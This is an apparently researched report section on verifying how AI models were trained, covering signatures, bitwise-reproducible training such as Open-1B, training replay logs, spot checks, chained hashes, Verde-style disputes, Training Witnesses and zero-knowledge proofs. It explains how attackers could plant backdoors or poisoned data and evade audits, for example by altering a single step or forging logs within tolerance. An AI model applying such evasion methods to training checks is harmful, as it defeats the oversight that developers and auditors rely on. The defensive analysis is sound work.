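Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves. Studies from 2023 and 2024, which Meiklejohn and colleagues cite, found that fewer than 2 percent of models on the site were signed this way. The figure predates the new tool, so it is a poor guide to current signing rates, but it does show that few people will manage keys voluntarily. Few authors signed their Python packages on PyPI either, a significant share of the signatures there could not be verified, and the registry dropped the feature. Maven Central, a registry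 for Java packages, instead requires signatures for publication.

Adoption will probably depend on whether hubs sign models automatically. Google announced plans to build the tool into model hubs' upload process. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that publishers already have to log in to upload a model, so a hub could use that login for Sigstore.

### Each measure against four attackers

The table assumes users run the checks and know which signer, source and measurement to expect. For signed weights, the build machine is the training cluster. The insider is an employee who can get a malicious change approved. The last row shows an independent rebuild for comparison.

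| Measure | Attacker swaps the file after release | Attacker controls the build machine | Attacker holds the signing key | Authorized insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature with a long-lived key | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Signature through Sigstore | Detects | Misses | Detects, if the publisher watches the log | Misses |
| SLSA level 2 record | Detects | Usually misses | Misses | Misses, but records the source used |
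| SLSA level 3 record | Detects | Prevents, unless the attacker controls the whole build service | Misses, but the key is harder to steal | Misses, but records the source used |
| Build in a protected machine (Kettle) | Detects | Prevents, except for physical attacks and malicious build scripts | Publisher has no key to steal | Misses, but records the source used |
| Zero-knowledge compilation | Detects | Detects | Publisher has no key to steal | Misses, but records the source used |
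| Signed model weights | Detects | Misses | Detects only with a log that the publisher watches | Misses changes made before signing |
| Independent rebuild | Detects | Detects | Detects | Misses |

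## Repeating a training run bit for bit

An independent rebuild catches an attacker on the build machine, and the same check would be valuable for a model. With ordinary training software, however, two runs with the same data, code and random seed tend to produce different weights, mainly because computers round numbers and different machines round at different points. The hashes of the original and repeated weights would therefore usually differ even if nobody had tampered with either run.

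### How rounding makes the order of a sum matter

Many developers train models in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives its layout as one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and seven for its digits. A leading 1 is implied rather than stored, so the format has eight binary digits of precision. That is enough for every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 only the even numbers fit.

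Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, which lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. In a tie, the standard rule picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256, so the 1 disappears. If the computer adds the two 1s first, it loses nothing:

```
(256 + 1) + 1  =  256 + 1  =  256
256 + (1 + 1)  =  256 + 2  =  258
```

Unlike ordinary addition, the floating-point addition computers use for numbers like these is not associative, so grouping the numbers differently can change the answer.

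Training involves sums with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most developers train on, divides each sum among many small workers that add at the same time. Suppose the terms are 256 and seven 1s, whose true total is 263:

| How the chip divides the sum | Result in bfloat16 |
|---|---|
| One worker adds from left to right | 256 |
| Two workers add four numbers each | 260 |
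| Four workers add two numbers each, then combine in pairs | 262 |
| Exact sum, rounded once at the end | 264 |

Real GPUs usually keep the running total in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. This makes the errors far smaller but doesn't remove them, since 16,777,216 plus 1 is still 16,777,216 in that format.

How a sum is split up depends on the chip's design and on how many GPUs share the work. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two other causes of variation. Some GPU routines let each worker add its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. Training software also chooses among several versions of a routine, sometimes by measuring which one runs fastest, and different versions add in different orders.

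A difference in the last digit matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If one weight is slightly off, the next predictions change slightly, and so do the adjustments to the other weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, data order and seed (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). The distance between the weights grew during training. An image classifier's final accuracy was 89.9, 90.2 or 90.7 percent, depending on the GPU.

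Even reruns of the same configuration can differ. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that the losses of seeded reruns differ by up to about 0.02 nats because the GPU adds numbers in a varying order. A nat is a unit of loss, and a model whose loss is 0.02 nats higher typically gives the correct next piece of text about 2 percent less probability. Lower precision makes the problem worse. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model of 8 billion weights across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many predictions changed with 4-bit numbers as with the 16-bit format bfloat16.

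An auditor could decide to ignore small differences, but Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider might hide harmful changes among them.

### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Determinism means that a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine and software. Bitwise reproducibility means that it gives the same result, to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware, such as a GPU and an ordinary processor. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but this doesn't provide bitwise reproducibility. Srivastava and colleagues had switched on the deterministic options in their experiment, and the three GPUs still produced different results.

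Training can be made deterministic with little slowdown. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported slowdown of 2 percent for Megatron Core, a library for training large models, as long as the hardware and the division of work stay the same. In principle this could be enough for a rebuild, because the definition of a reproducible build lets the publisher specify the environment, which could include the chips. But the rebuilder would then need a copy of the developer's cluster, which few outsiders can afford. If the order of the whole cluster's work is also fixed, bitwise reproducibility lets someone with one machine check a piece of what the cluster did.

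### The sources of variation and their fixes

Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, a company that has written a library called RepOps (short for reproducible operations). Its routines return identical bits on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. To do this, Gensyn had to settle every point on which the hardware might differ.

RepOps always adds numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains how a GPU can still do much of the work in parallel. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and each entry in the result is a separate sum. The GPU can compute thousands of entries at once, in any order, as long as it adds the terms within each entry one after another.

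Chips can also compute *a* × *b* + *c* either by multiplying, rounding, adding and rounding again, or with a fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end. In bfloat16, 17 × 17 is 289, which rounds to 288, so subtracting 288 leaves 0. The fused operation subtracts 288 from 289 before rounding and gives 1. Compilers choose different methods for different chips, so RepOps always keeps the multiplication and addition separate.

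Machines also differ in how they handle subnormals, which are numbers very close to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and Nvidia GPUs keep them by default. RepOps makes every machine replace them with zero, because Apple's GPUs can't keep them and the other machines can discard them. To take an average, ordinary processors divide directly, while Nvidia's software multiplies by the reciprocal, which can change the last bit of the result when the divisor is a number like 6. Gensyn uses the reciprocal on both.

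The same seed doesn't produce the same random numbers on every platform, because each platform has its own generator. On an Nvidia GPU, the numbers also depend on how the chip divides the work. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which computes the thousandth random number directly from the seed and the number 1,000, so any machine can compute it without generating the first 999.

The training text must also arrive in the same order. Ordinary data loaders change the order when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn's loader first arranges the text into a single sequence of equal windows, using only the seed and the lists of files, and then assigns them to the GPUs in turn. With 48 GPUs, GPU 0 gets windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU gets each window, but the sequence stays the same.

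Finally, the cluster has to average the gradients, which are the lists of adjustments to the model that each GPU calculates from its share of the text. Nvidia's communication library adds the gradients in an order that depends on the size and layout of the cluster. Gensyn's version adds the gradients of the eight GPUs in each machine in numerical order, then combines the machines' totals in fixed pairs.

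### The Open-1B training run

In September 2026 Gensyn published Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, which it had trained entirely with these routines. Training took 29.5 days on a cluster of 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs in six machines, which processed 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in 80,957 steps. At every step the cluster hashed the text, weights, gradients and optimizer state, which consists of running averages that help determine the next adjustment.

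Gensyn released the hashes, the full dataset of about 450 billion tokens, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, the training code and a program for auditing the run. The team also used the hashes during training, which was interrupted several times. After each restart, it compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones.

An auditor replays a typical step like this:

1. The auditor starts from the weights and optimizer state just before the step. If the step falls between two published checkpoints, this means replaying the steps since the earlier one.
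2. The auditor's machine takes the place of GPU 0. It runs that GPU's six batches one after another, each with four passages of 4,096 tokens, and averages the gradients.
3. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 47, and combines all the gradients in the order that the cluster used. It adds them as it goes, so it never has to store all 48.
4. It adjusts the weights, hashes the result and compares the hash with the published one.

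The audit would expose an intruder who briefly swapped a data file in the manner of SUNSPOT. The cluster would have hashed the poisoned text and the resulting weights, and an auditor replaying the step from the published dataset would get different hashes. The audit would not help if the poisoned text were already in the published dataset.

The audit program runs on ordinary CPUs, consumer Nvidia GPUs and Apple computers. Judging by the speed of Gensyn's cluster, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and 2.4 years to replay the whole run, and most people's computers are much slower. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose dividing the steps among many auditors. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so if the auditors confirm every step, they have confirmed the final model.

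This works only if the auditors together replay every step. An attacker who controls the cluster can replace the weights in a single step, and if nobody replays that step, all the others will still match. Auditors also have to trust each other's reports or repeat some of each other's work, as Debian's rebuilders do. The run results in a single hash, which is only Gensyn's claim until others have replayed the steps behind it, and the paper describes no completed audit by outsiders. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the hash "definitively proves" that Gensyn trained the model as declared.

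### What reproducibility cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared their system with PyTorch, a widely used training library, on the same model design and data. The figures are tokens per second:

| Version | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

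On one machine, the reproducible 16-bit version was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch. To save time, Gensyn trained Open-1B mostly with 8-bit numbers, and on six machines this was 5.2 times slower than PyTorch.

That factor somewhat understates the slowdown because it excludes hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, the system was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The comparison on six machines also favours RepOps because the slow network between them held PyTorch back more. On a single machine, PyTorch was 6.8 times faster than the 8-bit version even without hashing. Gensyn expects to remove nearly all the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

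By the end of training, the loss of Open-1B, which was trained with 8-bit numbers, was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the 16-bit PyTorch version, so it typically gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability. This gap is as large as the drop in Open-1B's loss on held-out text between its 50 billionth and 400 billionth training tokens. The lower precision probably caused the gap, rather than reproducibility itself, because fixing the order of a sum doesn't generally make it less accurate. A reproducible 16-bit run might have avoided most of the gap but would have taken about 1.7 times as long.

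The slowdown also limited how much text Gensyn could use to train Open-1B. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens, averages 31.9 on a set of standard tests, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B.

### What auditors of Open-1B can inspect

Gensyn has a commercial reason to promote this kind of checking. Gensyn's *Verde*, a company announcement, describes a market in which anyone can offer computing power for machine learning, whether from a data centre or a MacBook. Customers in such a market need a way to verify the work of suppliers they have no reason to trust. Gensyn also offers a product that reproduces a model's answers exactly, and the company's *Introducing REE* suggests using it to check whether a paid supplier ran the model.

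Auditors can read Open-1B's dataset and training code and run the audit program. But Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps, which does the arithmetic, a proprietary library. Gensyn also says in its documentation that its product for repeating answers includes proprietary components, which users download from its servers. If auditors can't read RepOps's source code, they have to check Gensyn's work with a program that Gensyn supplies. Any fault or backdoor in it would then affect all their audits, much as a compromised compiler affects every rebuilder who uses it.

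If another group wrote an independent version of RepOps with the same rules for ordering and rounding, and it produced the same hashes, auditors would no longer depend on Gensyn's library. The paper only summarizes these rules, so Gensyn would probably have to publish an exact specification first.

### Other ways to replay training

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to make different GPUs produce identical results without requiring them to add numbers in the same order. The trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds the result of each layer of the network to 32. Differences between chips normally affect only the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding removes them. This fails when a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds it up and another rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions, and an auditor with a different chip copies the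 logged decision whenever the auditor's own rounding would differ.

The method gave exact matches between three types of Nvidia GPU, both for the image classifier and for fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The main drawback is the size of the log. Auditors needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones, so it had to keep about 18 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. The log grows with the amount of text, so a step as large as Open-1B's would need about 166 gigabytes, even with a model as small as GPT-2. Arun and colleagues also object that the differences aren't guaranteed to stay within the extra bits, and that developers now prefer to train in lower precision, not higher.

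With Hawkeye, Badash and colleagues leave the developer's training unchanged and try to imitate the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. Nvidia doesn't fully document how its matrix hardware adds numbers, so they worked it out by testing chosen inputs. To measure its precision, for example, they had the GPU add 1, −1 and a tiny number, and made the tiny number smaller until it vanished from the result. They found that Ampere GPUs add the running total and the first eight products in one step, then add the other eight products. The newer Hopper GPUs add all sixteen products at once and keep one more binary digit.

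Hawkeye's imitation of the GPUs matched them bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. It requires nothing extra from the developer, and the auditor can accept a slow replay because it happens only once. But Badash and colleagues haven't yet replayed a complete model. To do that, they would also have to reproduce other operations, such as attention (the calculation that relates the words in a passage to one another), and the way the software combines small multiplications into large ones. So their claim that an auditor needs to know only which GPU the developer used holds for the hardware's small multiplications but not for a whole training run.

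CertiSum computes exact sums and rounds once, as in the last row of the table of 256 and seven 1s, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Exact arithmetic normally takes much more computation, but Rhyner and colleagues noticed that ordinary arithmetic is often already exact for 4-bit numbers. Their products have so few digits that they usually add up within the GPU's 24-digit total without any rounding. CertiSum runs a quick check on each result and recomputes it exactly if the check can't guarantee that no rounding occurred. For some kinds of calculation where the check rarely succeeds, it uses exact arithmetic from the start.

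In a 200-step test with an 8-billion-weight model, CertiSum produced identical weights on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. Training with it was 12 to 61 percent slower than ordinary 4-bit training at the larger input sizes, though still faster than 16-bit training, and 15 to 77 percent slower than ordinary 4-bit training at the smaller sizes.

| Method | Where results match | Largest test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
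| Deterministic mode of Megatron Core | Same hardware and division of work | Not given | 2% more time |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 117 million weights | 20–40% more time, large logs |
| Open-1B | Processors, Nvidia and Apple GPUs | 1.61 billion weights, full pretraining | 5 to 7 times slower |
| Hawkeye | Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors | Matrix multiplications only | None for the developer |
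| CertiSum | AMD and Nvidia GPUs | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | 12–77% more time |

Open-1B is the only demonstration that the approach works for the whole pretraining of a language model. But CertiSum's figures suggest that a slowdown of five times or more comes from Gensyn's current software and is not inherent to reproducibility. If those figures hold over a full run on a large cluster, the slowdown will be a much weaker objection for developers willing to train in 4 bits.

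### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

Gensyn's audit covers only pretraining, while a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on post-training. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples poses no new difficulty, because it works much like pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model produces much of its own training material. In each round, an inference engine (software built to generate text quickly) writes answers using the current weights. Programs or people score the answers, and a separate training engine then adjusts the weights.

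A rounding error in pretraining changes the weights slightly, but in reinforcement learning it can also change the text that the model learns from. The engine chooses each token partly at random. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if the number is below the model's probability for "yes". If it draws 0.61803, a machine that calculates the probability as 0.61804 writes "yes", and a machine that calculates 0.61802 writes something else. The rest of the answer will probably differ too, and so will its score and the resulting adjustment to the weights.

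The inference and training engines also often produce different results from identical weights, because they use different routines and levels of precision. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different subnetwork. The mismatch is a problem for developers as well as auditors. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents a version in which the engines' results match exactly and finds, by comparison, that the mismatch alone can make training unstable.

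Developers have therefore worked to close the gap for their own reasons. In November 2025, the teams behind the inference engine vLLM and the training library TorchTitan demonstrated reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-weight model in which both engines calculated identical values (vLLM, *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*). The same month, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* introduced routines that keep results identical when the engines split the model across different numbers of GPUs. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) extended exact agreement to Megatron, another training library, by making Megatron and vLLM follow a shared specification of every detail that affects rounding.

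Estimates of how much exact reproducibility slows the software vary. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that requiring identical bits would sacrifice the speed that developers gain from low precision and from processing many requests together. Rhyner and colleagues list reported slowdowns of 25 percent for IsoExec and 22 to 63 percent for the routines that handle different numbers of GPUs. Yet DeepSeek's engineers report in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they built deterministic routines for pretraining, post-training and inference with minimal loss of speed. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) lists exact agreement between the engines alongside changes that made text generation 48 times faster and training nine times faster. Those gains came from other optimizations, but they show that software can be sped up while keeping exact agreement.

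These projects mostly make two engines agree within one run, which doesn't by itself let an outsider repeat the run. In their comparison, Rhyner and colleagues don't credit either IsoExec or the routines for different numbers of GPUs with identical results on hardware from different makers. The reinforcement learning library verl comes closer to repeating a run. Its *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* includes a test that performs two complete training runs and checks that their scores match bit for bit. This works when the model gives a single answer to each question, but not when it calls external tools over several turns, because the tools' response times vary between runs and change the order in which requests reach the inference engine.

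### What developers can log and replay

The developer can log whatever would come out differently on a second run, and the auditor can treat the log as ordinary training data instead of regenerating its contents.

| Source of variation | What the developer can log | What replaying the log does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The answers, and the seed for each request | That the model wrote the answers, unless the auditor also repeats the sampling |
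| Asynchronous workers | Which checkpoint produced each answer, and when training used it | Whether the developer left out some answers |
| Live tools | Every response from a tool | That the tool really gave that response |
| Human ratings | Each rating and the answers it refers to | That a person gave the rating, or would give it again |

Asynchronous workers keep generating answers with slightly outdated weights while the training engine updates the model, so that no GPU has to wait. Small delays determine which answers arrive in time for a given training step. PyTorch's *Introducing torchforge* describes a framework that lets developers choose anything from strictly synchronous to fully asynchronous training. Synchronous training is easier to repeat but leaves expensive GPUs idle. A developer who keeps a complete log can still use the faster asynchronous method, because the auditor only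 needs to know the order in which training used the answers.

Live tools cause the same kind of problem as the remote translations in Arch Linux's build of grep. A web search may return different pages a month later, and a test program may depend on a service that no longer exists. Logging the responses solves this, just as archiving a build's inputs does, but the logs of a long agent task can be large and may contain private data.

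If the log contains the seeds and the engine gives identical bits on the auditor's machine, the auditor can also confirm that the model generated the logged answers. The engine recalculates the probabilities, repeats the random draws and should produce the same tokens. An answer that someone inserted by hand would almost certainly fail this test. The auditor cannot check human ratings this way, because a person may judge the same two answers differently on another day. If an insider changes a rating before it enters the log, the auditor's replay uses the altered rating and produces weights identical to those from the developer's run.

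## Checking a training run without repeating all of it

Many software packages take only minutes to rebuild, but training one of the largest models takes months on thousands of chips. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by repeating a small part of it, or by having the trainer supply evidence that others can verify with little work.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

The simplest method is to pick some steps at random and replay only those. Suppose an attacker altered *k* steps and the auditor replays each step with probability *p*. The auditor misses any one altered step with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of missing all of them is

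`P(all missed) = (1 − p)^k`

In a run of about 85,000 steps, slightly longer than Open-1B's, 1 percent is about 850 steps. If the auditor replays only that many, they will miss a single altered step 99 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of steps the auditor must replay to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered step.

| Altered steps | All escape a 1% replay | Replay needed for 95% detection |
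|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

Spot checks work well against a supplier who skips part of the training to save money. Someone who fakes a tenth of this run has to fake 8,500 steps, and a 1 percent replay is practically certain to include some of them. An intruder planting a backdoor can change far fewer steps. Each step of Open-1B processed 1,152 passages of text, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to add a backdoor. The intruder could instead overwrite the weights in a single step with those of a poisoned model trained elsewhere. If only one step is altered, doubling the replay to 2 percent lowers the intruder's chance of escaping only from 99 to 98 percent.

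Replaying 1 percent of the steps can also take far more than 1 percent of the computation. Open-1B's published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor who picked 1 percent of the steps at random would have to repeat more than a third of the run to reach them. Picking whole stretches of 100 steps takes less computation, but it lets an attacker put all the changes into one stretch. An auditor who replays 1 percent of the stretches would miss a hundred altered steps in the same stretch 99 percent of the time.

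### How chained hashes confine tampering

A replay is evidence about the released model only if the replayed steps belong to the run that produced it. The trainer can establish this by recording, at every step, hashes of the weights before the step, the data, and the weights afterwards:

```
step 500:  weights before 7c1e...  data 90ab...  weights after 3f52...
step 501:  weights before 3f52...  data 11d7...  weights after a86d...
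```

If an intruder replaces the weights between steps 500 and 501, the "before" hash of step 501 no longer matches the "after" hash of step 500. Anyone who reads the records can see the mismatch without replaying any steps. To avoid it, the intruder has to change the weights within a step. An auditor who replays that step will then get a different hash from the recorded one, because the step's starting weights and data do not produce the recorded result.

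If the chain of records starts from known initial weights and ends with the hash of the released model, any tampering with the weights leaves at least one false record. An auditor can detect a false record only by replaying that step. The trainer must publish the records before learning which steps the auditor will replay. Otherwise an attacker could alter only the steps that nobody was going to check.

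### Settling a dispute between two trainers

With a second trainer, a client can find the false record without guessing. In Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, the client has two or more parties train the same model from the same initial weights, data and settings. If their final hashes match, the client accepts the model. If the hashes differ, at least one trainer made a mistake or cheated, and a referee works out which one. Refereeing takes little computing power, so the client can do it.

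For two trainers and a run of 85,000 steps, a dispute could go like this:

1. Each trainer has saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and sends their hashes to the referee. Suppose the first seven match and the eighth differs. The trainers must have diverged within the 4,250 steps between those two checkpoints.
2. Both trainers rerun that stretch and save 20 checkpoints within it, which narrows the dispute to about 213 steps. Two more rounds narrow it to 11 steps and then to one.
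3. Both trainers rerun the disputed step and send a hash for every operation in it, such as each multiplication of two matrices. The referee confirms that these hashes combine into the checkpoint hash each trainer sent earlier, so neither can switch to a different account of the step.
4. The referee finds the first operation on which the trainers disagree and asks both for its details.

The referee's next step depends on where the details differ. If the trainers performed different operations, the referee looks up which one the client's model calls for. If they used different inputs, an honest trainer can prove that its input came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation on which both agreed. The referee has to recompute the operation only if the operation and its inputs match but the outputs don't. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

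The trainers bear most of the cost. Both have to train the whole model, using arithmetic that gives identical bits on every machine. During a dispute, they rerun less than 6 percent of the training if they use 20 checkpoints per round, and storing those checkpoints for a model with 8 billion weights takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints per round, they rerun about 1 percent but need a few terabytes of storage. Arun and colleagues put the total cost at less than ten times that of one ordinary run.

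Verde can expose a single wrong number in a single training step, as long as one trainer is honest. If all the trainers cheat in the same way, their hashes match and the referee has no dispute to settle. An attacker could cause this by compromising a data centre or software that the trainers share. Verde suits a client who buys computing power from strangers. For the developer of a very large model, the referee has little to compute, but someone still has to pay for a second run.

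### Cheap fingerprints and rare replays

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a method that needs no second trainer. They want researchers to be able to prove what data they trained a model on, for example to show that it had not already seen the test questions. A recording program runs alongside the training and does the following at every step:

1. It hashes the data and takes fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state.
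2. After the trainer's machines have adjusted the weights, it takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state and commits to them in a signed chain.
3. It derives a random number from these records. In 1 percent of cases, the number tells it to replay the step immediately and compare the results.

The trainer commits to the result before the random number appears, so it can't choose to behave honestly on only the steps the program will replay. Because the replay runs on the same machines, ordinary determinism is enough.

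Open-1B required hashing every weight, which was slow. Liu and Sharma instead hash a projection, a much smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights. For example, if a row of the model contains two weights, its projection might be 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. If an attacker raises the first weight by 0.04, the projection rises by 0.024, and the attacker has to lower the second weight by exactly 0.03 to hide the change. If the projection has *l* numbers per row, an attacker who alters a row must change at least *l* + 1 of its weights to keep the projection the same.

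Liu and Sharma also tried to evade the projection by training a model with 100 million weights to behave differently on chosen text while keeping its projection the same. The check still detected all the altered versions they report.

The method adds little overhead to training. A model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma measured this on two GPUs, so the overhead on a cluster of thousands is still unknown.

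They report near-certain detection of undeclared data in any amount that earlier research had found harmful. But they spread this data evenly over the run, so there were many altered steps to find. An attacker who puts all the poisoned text into one step still escapes detection about 99 percent of the time. The projections don't prevent this, because they show only that each step continues from the previous one. A poisoned step produces poisoned weights with a valid projection, and only a replay reveals that the declared data would have produced different weights.

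The mathematical guarantee is even weaker against an attacker who finds a change that the projection misses. A replay also compares one randomly chosen weight, but this exposes the change only if the attacker altered that weight.

### What Training Witnesses has to trust

The recording program holds the signing keys and runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy it, change it or forge its output. To test this, they gave an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a false certificate, and it failed. They acknowledge that this was not a full professional security audit. The SolarWinds attackers had months, and SUNSPOT could read other programs' memory on the build server, so the test is weak evidence that the program would withstand attackers like these. A zero-knowledge virtual machine could replace the disguised program with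 a mathematical proof, but Liu and Sharma chose the disguise for speed.

The auditor must also know the initial weights, since the training records could all be accurate even if those weights already contained a backdoor. A trainer could also hide extra data in the training code, so the code must be small, and the system measures its compiled size to check this.

Finally, the trainer gets only one attempt per run, and abandoning a run counts as a failure. Without this rule, an attacker could start again whenever a replay caught a false record. Liu and Sharma argue that this would be impractical anyway, because with a 1 percent replay rate an attacker would need 100 full training runs on average. That average holds only if the attacker alters about 460 steps. An attacker who altered a hundred steps would need fewer than three attempts on average, and one who altered a single step would nearly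 always succeed on the first. The rule is therefore essential against an attacker who can afford a few runs.

### Proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and SciCheck

Proof-of-learning, an earlier method that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, replays parts of a logged run. The trainer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. The auditor replays some of the stretches between checkpoints and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints. According to Arun and colleagues, the auditor chooses the stretches in which the weights changed most, assuming that honest training changes them in small steps.

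A forger can exploit both rules by keeping every movement small and every error within the tolerance. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers showed an attacker can construct logs that pass the check with less work than honest training takes.

In proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced in 2023, an auditor tests each checkpoint on the data that the trainer claims to have just used. A model predicts a passage unusually well for a while after training on it, so the test can reveal that the trainer left out declared data. It is much less useful for detecting added data, because a model that was also trained on some poisoned passages will still predict the declared ones well. Liu and Sharma tested a check of this kind and found that it could not reliably detect additions.

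SciCheck adapts proof-of-learning for scientists who check each other's work. The trainer publishes a plan for the run, and a second scientist trains a reference model under the same plan. That scientist compares gradient statistics from the two runs and then replays ten random stretches of 50 steps from the trainer's checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 2,700 runs of three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights.

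The statistics caught some crude tampering. One attack reversed the sign of randomly chosen gradient entries, which makes them cancel each other out. Reversing a share *s* of the entries reduces a measure of how strongly they agree to (1 − 2*s*)² of its untampered value, which is 64 percent when 10 percent of entries are reversed and 16 percent when 30 percent are. The check missed nearly all the weaker attacks and caught all the stronger ones.

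But when a trainer skipped part of the training and filled the gap with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics, the detectors distinguished such runs from honest ones little better than chance. Nearly all the audit's ability to catch fakes came from replaying stretches of the run. If a trainer fakes a share *s* of the run and the auditor replays *n* stretches, the trainer should escape with a probability of at most (1 − *s*)^*n*. With a tenth of the run faked and ten stretches replayed, this gives 35 percent, and between 31 and 49 percent of the fakes actually passed the replay. The auditor would need to replay 29 stretches to catch 95 percent of them. A trainer who tampers with just one stretch, for example to plant a backdoor, has a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of being caught, even in runs far shorter than a language model's.

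Some of the extra escapes were bad luck, but one shows the danger of accepting approximate matches. Replaying the image classifiers' training did not give identical results, so the auditor had to allow for differences. In one stretch, the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. The replayed weights differed from the recorded ones by 58 percent of the distance the weights had moved, which was within that auditor's tolerance of 65 percent.

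SciCheck takes between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model once, because the auditor has to train the reference model. The replays took less than 1.5 seconds. Since the reference run mainly supplies the statistics and the tolerance, exact reproducibility would make most of this work unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SciCheck against forgers who design their logs to survive replay. They also acknowledge that it doesn't yet chain the stretches together, so a trainer could submit an honest log from one run and the model from another.

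### The speed of zero-knowledge proofs

The mathematical proofs that Ron and Monperrus used for compilation can also verify training. The trainer proves that each step followed from the committed weights and data, and anyone can check the proof without seeing either. Because every step has a proof, an attacker who alters even one will almost certainly be caught.

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Liu and Sharma quote its proving time as just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. Recent systems can handle much larger models, but mostly for low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one such step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That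 is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. It also lists 17 to 31 seconds per step, on two to four GPUs, for the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), whose model size is not reported. Checking one of that system's proofs takes less than a fifth of a second.

Proving 85,000 steps at 122 to 249 seconds each would take one GPU four to eight months. Proofs of pretraining would take far longer, because each step adjusts all the weights and processes much more text. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that present methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, Open-1B's month of training would take about 40,000 years on the same cluster.

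Much of the slowdown comes from the arithmetic. AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while the proofs use exact whole numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one low-rank step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

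Exact arithmetic causes another problem. The trainer has to convert the model to whole numbers first, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the rounded one that GPUs normally perform. Peigné and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for checking a model's answers but not for proving how a particular training run went. They are right about a model already trained in the usual way, because the calculation covered by the proof would produce different weights from the ones released.

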